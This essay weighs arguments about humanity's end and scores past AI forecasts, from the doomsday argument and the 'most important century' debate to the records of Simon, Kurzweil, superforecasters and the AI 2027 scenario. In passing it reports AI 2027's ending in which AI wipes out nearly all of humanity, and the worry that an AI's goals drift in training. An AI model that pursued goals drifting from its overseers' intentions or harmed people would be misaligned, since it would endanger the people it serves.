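The doomsday argument needs no information about hazards. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in a 1983 lecture, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in *The End of the World* (1996). Another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, published his own version in 1993.

Gott thought of the idea when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. He had no reason to think he was visiting at a special time, so he gave a 50% chance that his visit was in the middle half of the wall's existence. That would mean the wall had between 2.7 and 24 years left, and it fell 20 years later.

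The same reasoning gives a simple formula. Suppose that the share of the total that already lies in the past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the whole thing ends before another *x* units have gone by is then

*P* = *x* / (past + *x*)

Homo sapiens has existed for 300,000 years, so this method gives a chance of 100/300,100, or about 0.03%, that the species will end within the next 100 years. The method can also count births instead of years. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. At the present rate of 130 million births a year, another 13 billion people would be born in the next century. The chance of an end within a century is then 13/130, or 10%.

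The second answer is 300 times the first, although both use the same formula and cover the same hundred years. They differ because so many people are alive now that the next century accounts for a much larger share of births than of time. Counting births instead of years also reduces the estimated period in which humanity has an even chance of ending from 300,000 years to about 900, which is how long another 117 billion births would take at the present rate.

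Counting births fits the argument better if we pick a person at random, because that person is more likely to have been born when there were many people. Counting years fits better if we pick a moment at random, like Gott's visit to the wall. We could also count only the people who know the doomsday argument. They have existed for about 43 years, so the chance that the last of them disappears within a century is 100/143, or 70%. That could happen because everyone died or because philosophers lost interest in the argument. The group we choose to count is called the reference class, and the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice.

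Carter and Leslie's version starts with an estimate of the risk and raises it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that humanity will end soon, after 200 billion births in total, and a 95% chance that it will continue until 200 trillion. Anyone alive today is roughly the 117 billionth person. A random person has a 1 in 200 billion chance of being the 117 billionth if humanity ends soon, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it lasts. Weighting the starting probabilities by these chances raises the risk of an early end from 5% to about 98%.

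A common reply is that the calculation leaves out the chance of existing at all. If humanity will have a thousand times as many members, there were also a thousand times as many chances for any given person to exist. Including that factor exactly cancels the other one, and the risk goes back to 5%. But this reply also has a strange consequence, which Nick Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". If physicists had two theories and one implied a trillion times as many observers, the philosopher could declare that theory almost certainly true without waiting for an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about which consequence is harder to accept.

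Gott's formula is easier to criticise, because people usually know more than how long something has lasted. It gives a woman of 80 an even chance of living to 160. The physicist Carlton Caves argued in 2000 that the rule works only for someone who knows nothing else about how long such things last. People know a good deal more than that about humanity, including how rare natural extinctions are and what kinds of technology are being developed.

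It is also unclear whose end the argument predicts. If posthumans belong to the reference class, it predicts an end to humans and their successors together. If they don't, humanity's place near the end of the list would also fit a world in which everyone's descendants became something else. The argument therefore can't distinguish extinction from pseudo-extinction.

### Is this an unusually important century?

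Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 series of essays that this could be the most important century in human history, mainly because he thought AI would more likely than not take over scientific research during it. He also pointed out that the present is already very unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become more than 10^70 times larger, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace can therefore last at most about 82 more centuries, in a history that might span many thousands of centuries.

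In 2019, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argued that people should start from the assumption that they are extremely unlikely to live at the most influential time in history. If humanity lasts a million centuries and we start with no reason to favor any one of them, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 100,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in an ordinary one. MacAskill thought the available arguments were too weak for this. He added that people have become better informed over time, so later generations will probably be better able to influence the future than we are.

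Ord and others replied that a million centuries should not all start with the same chance of being the most influential. A species can go extinct only once, and decisions that permanently fix its future leave less for later generations to decide, so the most influential centuries should tend to come early. Very strong evidence is also common in ordinary life. The chance that a stranger has a particular ten-digit telephone number is tiny, but seeing that number on their business card makes it nearly certain.

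On Karnofsky's figures, if the most influential century must be one of the 82 with fast growth, the chance that it is ours rises from one in a million to about one in 82, or 1.2%, even before considering AI. That assumption is open to doubt, because a slow-growing civilisation could also make a decisive choice. Still, MacAskill got million-to-one odds mostly by ignoring when we live. His starting point is also compatible with taking AI very seriously. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

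But his low starting odds are not evidence against extinction this century, because they assume that humanity will last a million centuries, which already rules out an end in this one. The most important century also doesn't have to be the last. If people in the 2050s made a decision that kept Homo sapiens safe for a million years, Karnofsky would be right that this century is the most important, even though Harari would be wrong that we are among the last generations.

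## How earlier predictions of this kind have fared

Von Foerster's population formula had clearly failed long before its final date, 13 November 2026. Predictions about AI are harder to score because the most important ones are not yet due. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a track record at predicting AGI until AGI arrives. But people have made many dated predictions about smaller steps. The pioneers of AI expected far too much progress, while many forecasters of the past five years have expected too little.

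### Simon, Vinge and Kurzweil

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong. In 1985 computers could not hold an ordinary conversation or find their way across a cluttered room. Simon had helped to write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and he expected similar methods to reproduce the rest of human thought. He did not predict the end of humanity, though, and argued that people would keep their jobs, because they could specialise in the work where machines had the smallest advantage.

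In 1958 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction, so it took 3.9 times as long as they had forecast. Stretching the 20 years in Simon's 1965 prediction by the same factor gives 2043, close to when AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI. One chess forecast is too little evidence for a correction factor, but it shows that a prediction can be far too early without the predicted event being impossible.

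Sceptics of that period did better. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI research was heading for a dead end, and for decades progress was much closer to his expectations than to Simon's. But he was also scornful of chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses his criticism as a case study, along with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer.

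Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence when the thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. But Vinge also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not passed. His thirty-year prediction was only about the means, so if somebody succeeds by 2030 with a larger version of the methods of 2023, his defenders could reasonably argue that the means existed on time. His claim about the end of the human era is even harder to judge, because he didn't define "shortly" and treated physical extinction as only one possibility.

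Ray Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger, have not yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, praise the first prediction for being testable, at least when it is stated as a computer passing the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil has bet money on it, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Alan Turing had expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. In a 2024 experiment, people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time after five minutes, so Turing's date was roughly two decades too early.

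Assessments of Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions differ. He judged 86% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of those predictions correct, and more than half of his predictions for 2019 false.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the year by which the chance reached 50%.

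The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They found no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

They had good reasons to expect this. People become skilled at a judgement when they make it repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. Forecasters who expect AI as soon as computers match the brain's speed are assuming that only grind remains,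 which many never defend.

The comparison with amateurs rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good all appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

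AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports Armstrong's breakdown of the predictions by occupation. Fifty-four percent of predictions by people working specifically on AGI gave a date 10 to 25 years away. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The people who had chosen to work on AGI were among the most optimistic.

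AI Impacts later found only weak evidence that forecasters favor dates about twenty years away, and little to suggest that a bias causes this. Selection bias is more plausible, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to have their predictions published. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count his poll as a single prediction.

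If AI researchers were just giving a comfortably distant date, their predicted wait would stay the same from one survey to the next. In AI Impacts' four surveys, it fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18. The latest figure is in the range the joke describes, but the predicted date has moved earlier. A habitual answer can also turn out to be right. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting a year between 2028 and 2037, and Metaculus's current date for the first general AI system falls in the middle of that range.

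### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, gave very low odds that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers, including three on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across those three and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all reflect the same rapid progress in language models.

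The same people were too hopeful about green technology, so they had not simply underestimated all new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

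A group with much shorter timelines did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of it leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
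|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

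Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

LEAP's short-range forecasts also look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the spring 2026 survey closed, one model's 80% time horizon had come within 18 minutes of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

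A single wrong number can cause a larger error in a long-range model than in a short-range one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built an influential model that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the real rate was 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second makes them 243 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, which was already easy by then, so most of the possible improvements had been made.

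Individual forecasters have had similar trouble this year. One blogger made predictions in January, and by early March the one about time horizons was clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first. The later dates from earlier surveys could still prove right, since HLMI hasn't arrived. But a forecaster who expects the next revision to go in the same direction should move the date earlier now. Three revisions are too few to show a pattern, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

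### How AI 2027 is doing

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, owes some of his reputation to a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right, but the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027* also acknowledges some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to limit chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not occur.

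*AI 2027* is a story, but it is fair to score it as a forecast too. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to a later date.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By mid-2025, the best model had scored 74.5% on a software test, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

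The 65% figure depends on the method. The group averaged across categories of prediction because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which it did not want to dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a corrected version, the horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace.

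In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The increase may not reflect faster progress, because the group had dropped some expired predictions and changed how it estimated AI's contribution to research. The group called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because the scenario had predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects into one, which had not happened. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over the work of human programmers at the leading company in mid-2027.

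Kurzweil's example is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when forecasters grade their own predictions. To its credit, this group published its calculations and judged its predictions to be behind schedule. Its weakest evidence concerns how much AI speeds up programmers, because it comes largely from asking them. In a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

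Other predictions are nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will come true. A sceptic's list, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Both of the list's predictions will be hard to score. For example, some people found the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face scary enough to count against the first.

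### Other reasons to believe the end is near

Some critics think people expect an AI apocalypse for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares the warnings with millenarian religion, in which believers expect a violent upheaval before a perfect age. In this pattern, a prophet warns a corrupt world of a coming disaster, people suffer, humanity is nearly destroyed, and a saviour brings paradise. In the AI version, superintelligence is the threat, the researcher who aligns it is the saviour, and paradise is an age of abundance without bodies or death. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

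The resemblance is real, but Thelot gets the full pattern only by combining the views of people who disagree. Kurzweil predicts most of the paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the destruction, and they promise no rescue if companies go ahead. The list of failed dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The list does show that people readily believe in an imminent end on poor grounds. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said they were living in the end times, and few of them can have been thinking of AI.

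In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which closely fits the religious pattern, atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Atomic bombs were later built, but no peaceful world state followed.

Forecasters might also have a more personal motive, the hope that AI will save them from death. The "Maes-Garreau law" holds that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to do so. Armstrong and Sotala could check this for 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not far above the 17% expected if the dates were spread evenly over sixty years.

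Self-selection has better support. Comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite the XPT report as finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meeting. Many members of that movement rank AI among the greatest dangers. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed. This could explain part of the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. But people who worry about a danger are also more likely to study it, so their worry alone is not a reason to dismiss their estimates.

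Similarly, a company may gain from telling investors that its product could transform the world. That is a good reason to discount what its executives say, but it has no bearing on whether the product will transform the world.

A person's motive for making a claim weakens their testimony but doesn't refute the claim. If someone would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger. Their arguments still need to be answered, because whether an AI's goals drift in training doesn't depend on who is worried about it. The same applies to people who find it comforting or profitable to believe that nothing much will change.

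### What a good short-range record is worth

Accurate predictions about benchmarks are some evidence that a person understands how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence that the person is right about whether AI will kill everyone. That also depends on the systems' goals, what they can do in the physical world and how people respond. In the XPT, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. One commenter on the tournament notes that some of the top performers in other forecasting contests give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but they are only a handful of people.

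*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI wipes out nearly all of humanity in 2030. In the other, people slow down, fix the alignment problem and survive. The two versions are identical until the autumn of 2027, and every prediction graded so far comes from the part they share, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for one ending over the other.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI still give them a reason to raise their estimates of the risk of extinction, though perhaps not by much. A superforecaster could reach the group's median of 0.38% by multiplying a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2100 by a 0.76% chance that it then kills everyone. Becoming certain that it will arrive would only double the estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The estimate would rise further if faster progress also made AI more dangerous once it arrived, as LEAP's experts think,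 but we can't work out by how much from anyone's record of predicting AI's results on mathematics tests.

Simon was wrong by decades about what machines would be able to do, but so far he has been right that people would still have jobs.
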